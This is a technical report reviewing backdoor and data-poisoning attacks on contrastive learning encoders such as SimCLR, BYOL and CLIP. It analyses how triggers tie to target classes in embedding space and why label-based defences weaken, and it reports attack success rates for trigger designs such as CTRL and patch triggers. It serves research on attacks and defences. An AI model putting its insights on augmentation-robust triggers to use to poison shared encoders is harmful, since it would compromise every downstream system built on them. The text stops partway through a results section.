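# Backdoor attacks on contrastive learning: how they act on the embedding space, and why defences that rely on class labels weaken

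## Contrastive learning, backdoors and the claim to be tested

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose. In an image classifier that learns from labelled examples, the attacker can plant the rule by mislabelling some of them. Contrastive learning does not allow this because it trains a network on images without class labels. It produces an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector called an embedding. Other people then build their own systems on that encoder. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) says backdoors in encoders are a severe threat because one encoder can be reused for many different tasks.

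### Two ways to train a classifier

An image classifier consists of an encoder f, which computes an embedding f(x) from an image x, and a classifier g, which maps the embedding to a class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, write the whole model as h = g∘f. Supervised learning trains both parts together on pairs (x, y) of an image and its label, usually by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This produces an encoder and a set of decision boundaries, the surfaces in embedding space where the predicted class changes.

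Contrastive learning trains only the encoder f. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each image, called views, using augmentations such as cropping, blurring and colour changes. Training pulls together the embeddings of two views of the same image (a positive pair) and pushes apart the embeddings of views of different images (negative pairs). Someone, often at another organisation, later trains a downstream classifier g on the finished encoder, using a labelled dataset that may be quite small. Researchers commonly judge an encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on top. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) reached 76.5% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching a standard supervised network.

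### The contrastive loss, with numbers

Most contrastive methods use some version of the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images and text. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, give it in a convenient form, which in slightly different notation is:

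$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{a \cdot p/\tau}}{e^{a \cdot p/\tau} + e^{a \cdot n_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{a \cdot n_K/\tau}}$$

Here a is the embedding of one view, the anchor, p is the embedding of its positive partner, and n₁ to n_K are the embeddings of K negatives. The denominator therefore has K + 1 terms, one for the positive and one for each negative. The dot product, written a · p or a · n, measures similarity. Since all the vectors have length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the logarithm is natural.

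Suppose the anchor is a cropped view of a photograph of a dog. The positive is a blurred view of the same photograph, one negative shows a different dog, and the other shows a lorry. With τ = 0.5 and some made-up similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to anchor | Divided by τ | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, blurred (positive) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 |
| Different dog (negative) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.49 |
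| Lorry (negative) | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.45 |

The exponentials add up to 6.89, the positive's share is 4.95/6.89 = 0.72, and the loss is −log 0.72 = 0.33. If all three candidates were equally similar to the anchor, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. If training raises the positive's similarity to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.28. If the other dog's similarity to the anchor rises to 0.7 instead, the loss rises to 0.65.

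So the loss pushes the two dogs apart, although anyone labelling the photographs would put them in one class. He and colleagues describe InfoNCE as the log loss of a classifier that tries to pick out the positive from K + 1 options. Those options are whichever images are at hand, and they change from step to step. Dogs do tend to end up near other dogs, or a linear classifier could not reach 76.5%, but that is because they look alike to the network, since nothing in the loss refers to dogs. How the push is shared among the negatives depends on the temperature, τ. At τ = 0.5, the other dog weighs about three times as much as the lorry in the denominator. At 0.07, the value He and colleagues used, it weighs more than 5,000 times as much, so nearly all the push falls on the closest negatives.

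When Chen and colleagues used random cropping as the main augmentation, they suspected that the network was matching views by colour alone, since two patches of one photograph usually have similar colours. Distorting the colours as well removed this shortcut and gave much better embeddings. The network can lower the contrastive loss by using any pattern that both views keep, even one unrelated to what the picture shows, and a backdoor trigger can be such a pattern.

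### Five methods

Five methods recur in the experiments on backdoors.

- SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes its negatives from the current batch, so that a batch of N images gives each positive pair 2(N − 1) of them.
- MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches as negatives and computes them with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.
- BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) presented in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, has no negatives: one network learns to predict the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the other view.
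- SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, drops the slow copy as well and blocks the training signal on one of its two branches, without which every image collapses to the same vector.
- CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images and their captions, with each image and its own caption as a positive pair and the mismatched combinations in a batch as negatives.

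CLIP can also act as a downstream classifier without further training. The user writes one sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification. They used it to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

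BYOL and SimSiam are contrastive only in a loose sense, and Grill and colleagues, who introduced BYOL, distinguish it from "contrastive methods". Security researchers usually count them as contrastive anyway, as Li and colleagues do with BYOL. Including BYOL is useful because it has no negative pairs, so an attack that succeeds against it cannot depend on them.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated the pull and the push in the loss. Embeddings of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere, usually one with a hundred or more dimensions. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs on that sphere, and uniformity is the even spread of all embeddings over it. Wang and Isola measure each with a loss that is lower when the property is stronger:

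$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\big[\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}\big]$$

The first average is over positive pairs, and the second is over pairs of inputs drawn independently from the data. The constants α and t are positive. With α = 2, the two views of the dog photograph above, which have similarity 0.8, contribute 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the alignment loss.

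Wang and Isola then proved that, as the number of negatives M goes to infinity, the contrastive loss minus log M converges to a sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one term, and perfect uniformity minimises the other if an encoder can achieve it. On a finite dataset, perfect alignment maps all the views of an image to a single point and leaves gaps between the points, so no encoder can achieve both and training settles on a compromise.

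If the embeddings of a class form a tight cap on the sphere, a linear classifier can separate the cap from the rest of the sphere with a flat cut. An attacker who can move an image's embedding into the cap can therefore make the classifier give the image that class's label, without changing the classifier.

### A backdoor in supervised learning

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the standard backdoor attack on supervised learning in *BadNets*. They copied some images of handwritten digits, added a small pattern of bright pixels (in one version a single pixel) to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the copies' labels to another digit, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. The pattern is called the trigger, and the new label is the target class. Because the pattern predicts the new label perfectly, the network learns to associate the two alongside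 its normal task.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. High clean accuracy keeps a user who tests the model on ordinary images from noticing the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of original and target digit. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.9%.

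The traffic-sign detector was a harder test. A sticker-sized yellow square, bomb or flower on a stop sign made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign in 90.3% to 94.2% of cases. Average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. Outside the dataset, the network also classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

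In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 10% was enough. Later attacks need less poisoned data. In 2023, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and got attack success rates of 31.5% to 99.7% on supervised learning, depending on the trigger and dataset.

Gu and colleagues also tested a case closer to the reuse of an encoder. They trained a backdoored network on American signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 61.6% on triggered images, against 74.9% on clean ones. The backdoor had survived in the layers that compute the embedding, but it only caused errors. An attacker on contrastive learning has the harder task of making a classifier that somebody else trains later assign triggered images to a chosen class.

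### Two kinds of attacker

*DEFUSE* (2026) divides attacks on self-supervised encoders, which include contrastive encoders, into data poisoning and direct manipulation of training. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) divides attacks on contrastive learning the same way.

The poisoner can only alter or add a small share of the training data. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, assume such an attacker, who knows neither the encoder nor the training procedure but has a few images of the target class. They consider this realistic because developers gather unlabelled data in bulk from public sources such as the web. The poisoned images enter training without labels, so the training itself must create any link between the trigger and a class. CLIP is a partial exception,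 since an attacker who can rewrite a caption controls something close to a label.

The other attacker trains or alters the encoder and then releases it. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two such attackers, a dishonest provider and a third party who adds a backdoor to someone else's clean encoder and republishes it. Both have unlabelled images and at least one image of the target class, but no access to the victim's labelled data or to the training of the downstream classifier. *DSBA* (2026) still assumes this kind of attacker, who controls all of pre-training but does not know the later tasks. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' work falls between the two types, running the training and able to change anything in it, but mostly just poisoning the data.

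Results from the two settings are not interchangeable. An attacker who controls the encoder can write a loss that directly pulls triggered images towards the target class. If the attack succeeds, it shows that such an encoder can exist, and perhaps that defences miss it, but it is no evidence that ordinary contrastive training would produce one from poisoned data.

### The claim

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of published attacks and defences, attributes the difference between attacks on contrastive and supervised learning to the lack of explicit class labels. Without them, attacks "manipulate the geometry of representations rather than decision boundaries". Representations are what this report calls embeddings, and their geometry is which inputs lie near which others.

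Read literally, the second half of that sentence is too strong. An encoder alone assigns no classes, so an attack success rate can be measured only with a downstream classifier, which has decision boundaries. A linear classifier's boundary between two classes is the set of embeddings for which both classes get the same score. For CLIP's zero-shot classifier, it is the set of embeddings equally similar to the two class sentences. The classifier assigns a triggered image to the target class when the image's embedding falls on the target's side of the boundary. The victim sets that boundary, usually with clean labelled images, but its position depends on the embeddings that the backdoored encoder gives those images, so the attacker influences it only indirectly. Li and colleagues describe this in much the same way in their 2022 paper. Kuniyilh and Machacy later use a milder wording, "rather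 than only output decision boundaries", which is the version worth testing and contains three separate claims.

One claim is that the trigger works through the embedding, meaning that triggered images land among the embeddings of the target class before any classifier is trained. This is a stronger claim than that the trigger acts by changing the embedding, which is trivially true of every backdoor, including BadNets, because the classifier g receives only f(x). The stronger claim would be false if triggered images formed a separate cluster that the downstream classifier happened to assign to the target class. In supervised learning, a separate cluster would be enough for the attack to work, since a changed label can attach it to any class.

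The next claim is that the contrastive objective moves triggered images there. Only poisoning experiments can support this claim, for the reason given above. If it is right, a trigger that augmentation tends to destroy should work badly, because the two views of a poisoned image would no longer share it. If the pull between positive pairs causes this movement, methods without negatives should also be vulnerable.

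The last claim is that label-based defences therefore fail, and both the failure and its cause need checking. Kuniyilh and Machacy give two reasons in different passages. One is that contrastive learning has no class labels for such a defence to use. The other is entanglement, the mixing of triggered and target-class inputs in embedding space. These explanations have different implications for a defender. If missing labels were the only problem, a defender could wait and run the existing defence on the downstream classifier, which does have labels. If entanglement is the cause, waiting will not help, because a method that looks for poisoned images as a separate group will not find one. Some of these defences may also be weak in supervised learning, and only a test of the same defence on comparable supervised and contrastive attacks can rule that out.

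## Theory: how training on positive pairs can tie a trigger to a class

In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which contrastive training itself could move triggered images towards a class. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint trigger to some images of the target class, at most 1% of the training data, and training then proceeds as usual. The trigger strengthens a few spatial frequencies, so it covers the whole image and cropping rarely removes it. The attacker never alters images of other classes, so it is not obvious why the attack should affect them.

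### Expanding a positive pair

Let x be a clean image of the target class, r the trigger, and x∗ the image with the trigger added. Li and colleagues assume that the encoder mixes the two:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r), \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The mixing weight α is the share of the embedding that comes from the trigger. (It has nothing to do with the exponent α in Wang and Isola's alignment loss.) A superscript plus marks the other view, so training tries to make f(x∗) and f(x∗⁺) similar. Multiplying out their inner product gives:

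$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = \underbrace{(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}_{\text{image term}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)}_{\text{trigger term}} + \underbrace{\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big)}_{\text{cross term}}$$

The image term would rise during training even without an attack. The trigger term rises as the encoder learns to recognise the trigger in both views. No inner product of unit vectors can exceed 1, so once these two terms are near their limits, the total can only grow through the cross term, as the target-class image and the trigger become more similar. With α = 0.5, the image and trigger terms can contribute at most 0.25 each. The total can then reach at most 0.5 if the similarity between the image and the trigger is 0, and 0.9 if it is 0.8.

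### The lower bound

To get a theorem from this, Li and colleagues assume alignment and uniformity. Alignment here means that the two views of any input have a similarity of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, and that the two views of the trigger have a similarity of exactly 1. Putting the maximum value of 1 into the image and trigger terms leaves at least 2α(1 − α) − ε for the cross term, and therefore

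$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ \geq\ 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to an image x̃ from another class, say a dog when the target class is "lorry". Its similarity to a lorry is (1 − α) f(x̃)·f(x) + α f(r)·f(x). If embeddings are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, almost all pairs are nearly at right angles, so the dog's own contribution averages about zero. Only the trigger's contribution remains, which gives their Theorem 5.1:

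$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)\big] \ \geq\ \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

So the triggered dog resembles a lorry, although no poisoned image contained a dog. With ε = 0.1 the bounds are:

| Mixing weight α | Trigger and target-class image, at least | Triggered image of another class and target-class image, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
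| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column peaks at α = 1 − √(ε/2), where the bound equals 1 − √(2ε). Li and colleagues predict from this that a medium-strength trigger works best. A faint trigger hardly changes the embedding, and an overpowering one crowds out the image content that links the poisoned images to their class.

The theorem does not prove this, because it gives only a lower bound. At α = 0.95 the cross term has a total weight of 0.095, less than the permitted shortfall of 0.1. A positive pair can then satisfy the alignment assumption whether or not the trigger resembles the class, and the true similarity could be −0.05 or 0.9. The bound also falls only when alignment is imperfect. With ε = 0.01 the peak moves to α = 0.93, where the bound is 0.86, and with ε = 0 the bound is α and never falls. Li and colleagues did find that entanglement rose and then fell as they strengthened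 the trigger, which is compatible with their theorem but not implied by it.

The proof also uses the same α for training and testing, although an attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time, as Li and colleagues did by default. The training strength determines the lower bound on f(x)·f(r), which is then multiplied by the test strength. Poisoning at α = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.80, and testing at α = 0.9 brings it to 0.72. The best lower bound with the same α for both is 0.55.

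Li and colleagues, in their 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive attacks, explain the middle optimum without the algebra. The content of the poisoned images ties them to the rest of the target class, and the trigger ties them to one another. The attack needs both links, so the encoder must use both the content and the trigger. A classifier trained on labels doesn't need this balance. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a poisoned classifier. In this model, the network can form a trigger detector whose contribution to the target class grows with the fourth power of the trigger's size, so doubling the size multiplies the contribution by 16.

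### Does an encoder really mix embeddings?

Li and colleagues say that linear mixing holds approximately for encoders with "linear mixability", and cite mixup in support. But mixup is a training method. As *i-Mix* (2020) describes it, mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, then trains a classifier on the result. *i-Mix* adapts the method to contrastive learning. *Beyond Instance Discrimination* (2022) instead adds a loss that pulls the embedding of a blended image towards the blend of the two images' embeddings. That loss would be largely unnecessary if encoders mixed linearly without it. Standard SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam have no such loss.

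A more serious problem is that the proof treats embeddings as vectors of length 1, but a blend of two such vectors is shorter than 1 unless they point the same way. With α = 0.5 and image and trigger embeddings at right angles, the blend has length 0.71, and its inner product with an identical second view is 0.5. The alignment assumption requires this inner product to be at least 1 − ε, which is possible only if f(x) and f(r) nearly coincide, so the theorem assumes its conclusion.

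*Beyond Instance Discrimination* rescales its blends to length 1. Rescaling CTRL's blends in the same way removes most of the pull between the image and the trigger. If the two views of the image have identical embeddings, and so do the two views of the trigger, then the two blends are also identical. Their similarity is 1 however little the image and the trigger have in common, so training for alignment does not bring them closer together.

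The argument works again if the two views contain the object and the trigger in different proportions, as random crops often do. Suppose one crop is mostly trigger (α = 0.8) and the other mostly lorry (α = 0.2). When f(x) and f(r) are at right angles, the rescaled blends have a similarity of 0.47. Raising the similarity of f(x) and f(r) to 0.5 lifts this to 0.79, so training now encourages the link. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions the extreme case, in which one view shows the trigger and the other shows the target-class object. Such a positive pair ties the trigger to the class directly, without the need for linear mixing.

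The encoder can also align such a pair by becoming insensitive to the trigger. The proof treats α as a constant, but α depends on training. If augmentation usually removes the trigger from one view, training will tend to reduce α towards zero. If the trigger usually remains in both views, it helps the encoder match them, as colour did in the early SimCLR experiments, and α stays high. The attack therefore works best with a trigger that augmentation preserves, on images whose crops vary in how much of the object they show.

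### Triggers on an augmentation graph

Another line of theory does without linear mixing. It uses the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that HaoChen and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) explains it with a graph in which every possible view of every training image is a node. The edge between two views x and x′ has the weight

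$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar{x})\big]$$

where 𝒜(x | x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns the original image x̄ into the view x. The weight is thus the probability of getting both views from the same original. Minimising the spectral loss is equivalent to factorising the normalised matrix of these weights. Views that heavy edges connect, directly or in chains, therefore tend to receive similar embeddings.

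On this graph, a poisoned photograph of a lorry connects ordinary views of the lorry to views dominated by the trigger. Trigger-dominated views look much the same whichever photograph they come from, so they also connect the poisoned photographs to one another. These are the two links in Li and colleagues' 2023 explanation, and here they depend only on which views augmentation can produce.

In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar graph to study spurious attributes, such as the background in photographs of birds. A trigger can be seen as an attribute of this kind, though the paper is not about backdoors. Their model has two classes and an attribute with two values, which gives four groups of equal size. They concluded that if augmentation changes the apparent class more often than it changes the attribute, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings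 will follow the attribute instead of the class. To check the condition on real data, they trained classifiers to tell the groups apart and counted the errors on augmented images. On all four datasets they measured, images were more strongly connected through the attribute than through the class.

A trigger meets the same condition if it survives cropping when the object does not. The model fits poorly in other respects. In the model, half the images in each class have the attribute, whereas CTRL poisons at most 1% of the data and only within the target class. A triggered dog is not on the training graph, so the graph does not determine where the encoder places it. That depends on how the encoder generalises to an unfamiliar combination. The theory explains how a trigger can acquire a strong direction in embedding space near the target class, but it does not guarantee that the trigger will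 outweigh everything else in a new image.

### Poisoned images as each other's negatives

Li and colleagues use uniformity to put the dog and the lorry at right angles, but they do not apply it to pairs of poisoned lorries, which are also negative pairs. At α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, their proof gives the target-class images a similarity of at least 0.8 to the trigger. Vectors this close to one direction must have an average similarity of at least 0.64 to one another, whereas an even spread would give about zero, so training cannot fully achieve both this closeness and uniformity.

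Sun and colleagues argue that this conflict limits attacks with a fixed trigger. Alignment associates the trigger with the class, but uniformity weakens the association by pushing apart different poisoned images, which share the trigger. To test this, Sun and colleagues recorded the alignment and uniformity losses of poisoned images while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Their own attack optimises the trigger against a simulated training run, and the pattern can differ from image to image. Its poisoned images had a lower alignment loss and a much higher uniformity loss than those of CTRL and an earlier attack that uses a small patch. This fits the argument but is weak evidence about causes. A high uniformity loss means that the poisoned images lie close together, which a successful attack would produce whatever the reason for its success.

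How strongly the negatives push poisoned images apart depends on the training settings. Li and colleagues used batches of 512 images, which gives each view 1,022 negatives. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about eight of a poisoned view's negatives come from other poisoned images. If half of each poisoned embedding comes from the trigger and the images are otherwise unrelated, two poisoned images have a similarity of 0.5 after rescaling. At the temperature of 0.5 used for SimCLR in these experiments, each poisoned negative then counts 2.7 times as much in the loss as an unrelated image. At 0.07, the temperature in the original MoCo experiments, it would count more than 1,200 times as much.

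Li and colleagues (2022) and Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, planted backdoors in BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negative pairs. The attacks must therefore depend on the pull between positive pairs. However, the two methods are not consistently easier to attack than SimCLR, as they should be if negatives were the main obstacle. In the 2022 experiments, CTRL succeeded less often on BYOL than on SimCLR with CIFAR-10, but more often on SimSiam than on SimCLR with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Larger batches, which give SimCLR more negatives, generally helped the attack, perhaps because they also provide more positive pairs.

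This record is probably mixed because methods without negatives still need something to stop all embeddings collapsing to a single point. Sun and colleagues count SimSiam's blocked training signal as its form of uniformity. Chen and colleagues tracked an earlier poisoning attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using MoCo, which has negatives, and BYOL, which doesn't. With both methods, the attack's success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. They suspect that uniformity weakens the association between trigger and class late in training. If they are right, the spreading of embeddings in general works against the attack, and negative pairs are just one source of that spreading.

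### What happens to the rest of the image

Even a perfect association between trigger and class may not be enough for the attack to work reliably. Suppose that the trigger's embedding is identical to a lorry's and at right angles to a dog's. In the mixing model, after rescaling, the embedding of a triggered dog has a similarity of 0.71 to the lorry's at α = 0.5 but only 0.24 at α = 0.2, where it is still mostly the dog's. For the attack to work reliably, the trigger must also suppress the dog's contribution to the embedding.

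Chen and colleagues make this suppression the centre of their account. They take the embedding u of a target-class image and the embedding v of a triggered image from another class, and split v into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = c\,u + v_\perp, \qquad c = v\cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

An attacker who controls training can maximise the cosine directly. Chen and colleagues say that this raises c, which they call alignment, and shrinks v⊥, which they call compression. They hypothesise that earlier poisoning attacks were weak because they provided only alignment. Their paper writes α for c, but here α is the mixing weight.

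For a single image, raising c and reducing ‖v⊥‖ are the same change, because a vector of length 1 satisfies c² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1. Raising c from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, reduces ‖v⊥‖ from 0.8 to 0.6. Chen and colleagues' gradients push c towards infinity, but the c of a unit vector cannot exceed 1. Dropping the length restriction does not separate the two effects, because the cosine depends only on the ratio between ‖v⊥‖ and c.

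The distinction does mean something for a group of images. If m is the mean of the triggered embeddings, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|v-u\|^2 = \|m-u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|v-m\|^2$$

so the group can be far from u because its centre is in the wrong place or because its members are scattered. Suppose that every triggered image has c = 0.8, which makes the left-hand side 0.4. The images might all share one embedding, in which case there is no scatter and the whole 0.4 comes from the position of the centre. Or their v⊥ parts might point in different directions and cancel out, leaving 0.04 for the centre and 0.36 for the scatter. The average similarity to u is identical, but one group is a tight cluster to the side of the target and the other is a loose cloud around it. A defence that looks for a separate cluster has a much better chance against the former.

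*BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents an attack on image-text models, gives conditions under which one loss term pulls the triggered embeddings towards their mean and a separate term pulls that mean close to the centre of the target class. The attacker uses both terms to design the trigger, so these results do not show that ordinary contrastive training would have the same effect with an arbitrary trigger.

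Chen and colleagues' evidence for compression comes from an encoder whose training they controlled. The singular values of its embedding matrix shrank, meaning that the embeddings varied less and along fewer directions. This confirms that the embeddings collapsed, but it cannot show that compression is a separate cause, because triggered embeddings that all converge on the target direction will lose variety anyway.

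The part of the idea that still holds concerns the training data. CTRL adds the trigger only to target-class images. If the target class is lorries, no training image shows the trigger with a dog, so the encoder never learns to ignore the dog. Noisy Alignment's poisoned images combine a target-class picture with a triggered picture of something else, so random cropping sometimes makes a positive pair of the two. The encoder can align a triggered dog with a clean lorry only by discarding what is specific to the dog. In the mixing model, this means a higher α whenever the trigger is present.

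The embeddings of clean images near the target may also shift. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) mainly studied text encoders in image generators. They found that a backdoor displaces the embeddings of ordinary prompts related to the target concept, mostly along a few directions. They attribute this to the attack holding the target nearly still while triggered inputs converge on it, which pushes neighbouring embeddings away. They report the same kind of local distortion in contrastive learning, which they tested with Noisy Alignment. Splitting v into two parts does not capture this distortion because the split describes only the triggered images.

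### Does invariance help or harm?

In 2022, Li and colleagues speculated that robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to cause a mistake, may come with greater vulnerability to backdoors. Alignment makes embeddings invariant to augmentation, and an encoder with this invariance should also withstand adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that found self-supervised learning more robust in this way. But where the views of triggered and target-class images overlap, the same invariance pulls their embeddings together.

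Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) found in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that contrastive encoders are less robust to such perturbations than supervised ones. They trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with and without labels, using similar augmentations. One standard attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 95.4% to 15.7%, and that of the contrastive network from 92.7% to 8.3%. Training an encoder to be invariant to random crops and colour changes evidently does not make it invariant to changes that an attacker has optimised.

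Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap in robustness to uniformity, which pushes apart images of the same class, such as two dogs. This spreads the class out and leaves many images close to a decision boundary. Images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class when the contrastive loss used labels, but only 1.19 times as far apart when it did not. Detecting and removing likely same-class negatives closed up to 68% of the gap in robustness. BYOL, which has no negatives, was slightly more robust than the supervised network in their ImageNet tests.

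The proposed trade-off therefore does not hold across methods. Attackers can backdoor both SimCLR, which is more sensitive to small perturbations than a supervised network, and BYOL, which is about as robust as one. The argument that invariance exposes an encoder to backdoors does not depend on the claim about perturbations, but it applies only to triggers that the encoder's augmentations preserve. When Sun and colleagues added blurring to the augmentations on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is what guessing among 100 classes would give.

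## Experiments that poison unlabelled images

The theory explains why contrastive training might move triggered images into a target class. To show that it does, researchers need an experiment in which the attacker can only alter or add images and the victim trains the encoder in the usual way. Since 2021, they have tried several ideas about what links the trigger to the class, and most of their attacks also test those ideas.

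### A patch on a single class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, reasoned that an encoder will link a trigger to a class if the trigger appears on images of that class and nowhere else. They pasted a small coloured square at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder on this data without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on a small clean labelled set. Then they pasted the square on every validation image.

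When the target class was Rottweiler and the poisoned encoder was trained with MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, the classifier mistook 458 patched images for Rottweilers, compared with 25 for a clean encoder. For BYOL, the count rose from 32 to 966. The validation set has 4,950 images of other classes, so the attack success rates were about 9% for MoCo v2 and 20% for BYOL. Accuracy on images without the patch did not fall.

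Saha and colleagues ran the experiment with ten pairs of target class and trigger and six training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF (a relative of BYOL that also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours) all pull together two views of an image. Of the other three, Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, RotNet trains it to recognise an image's rotation, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in an image's hidden parts.

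| Training method | Pulls two views together | Patched images mistaken for the target class, clean encoder | Same, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | No | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | No | 49 | 63 |
| Masked autoencoder | No | 13 | 82 |

We would expect this if the pull between positive pairs creates the link, but poor encoders could also explain it. Jigsaw and RotNet reached only about 20% clean accuracy, against 50% to 62% for the three methods that the attack affected. An encoder that can barely recognise a Rottweiler has not formed a clear group of Rottweiler images for the trigger to join.

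The masked autoencoder is a better comparison because it was accurate (about 64%). Its count rose sixfold, but its success rate still reached only 1.7%. However, Saha and colleagues retrained the whole autoencoder on clean labelled images but froze the other encoders. Such retraining can remove much of a backdoor. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that it cut the success rate of one attack on SimCLR from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues mention both explanations and leave the question open.

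Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. With MSF, the count rose from 24 to 2,520 when the target was ambulances but fell from 15 to 14 when it was Rottweilers, so a score from a single target class is weak evidence of how well an attack works in general.

To test whether the trigger must appear only on images of one class, Saha and colleagues pasted it on a random 5% of all images. This lowered MoCo v2's accuracy on patched images by 4.9 percentage points compared with a clean encoder. The targeted attack lowered it by 4.5 points with a tenth as many poisoned images.

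One experiment on the full ImageNet poisoned every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the data. The classifier mistook 1,013 patched images for Rottweilers, only 2% of the patched images from other classes. But its other most common mistakes were also dog breeds, such as Dobermans. The trigger had moved images towards a region of embedding space that several similar classes share, which is hard to explain if it had simply become a signal for one label.

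### Triggers that survive augmentation

Li and colleagues (2022) attributed the patch's modest success to augmentation. Random cropping often removes a small square from a view or cuts it in half, so the encoder learns little from that poisoned image. CTRL's frequency pattern covers the whole image, which avoids this problem. They added it only to the colour channels, where people are less likely to notice a change.

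They compared CTRL with the patch on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| Patch at random positions | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Patch always in the lower right corner | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

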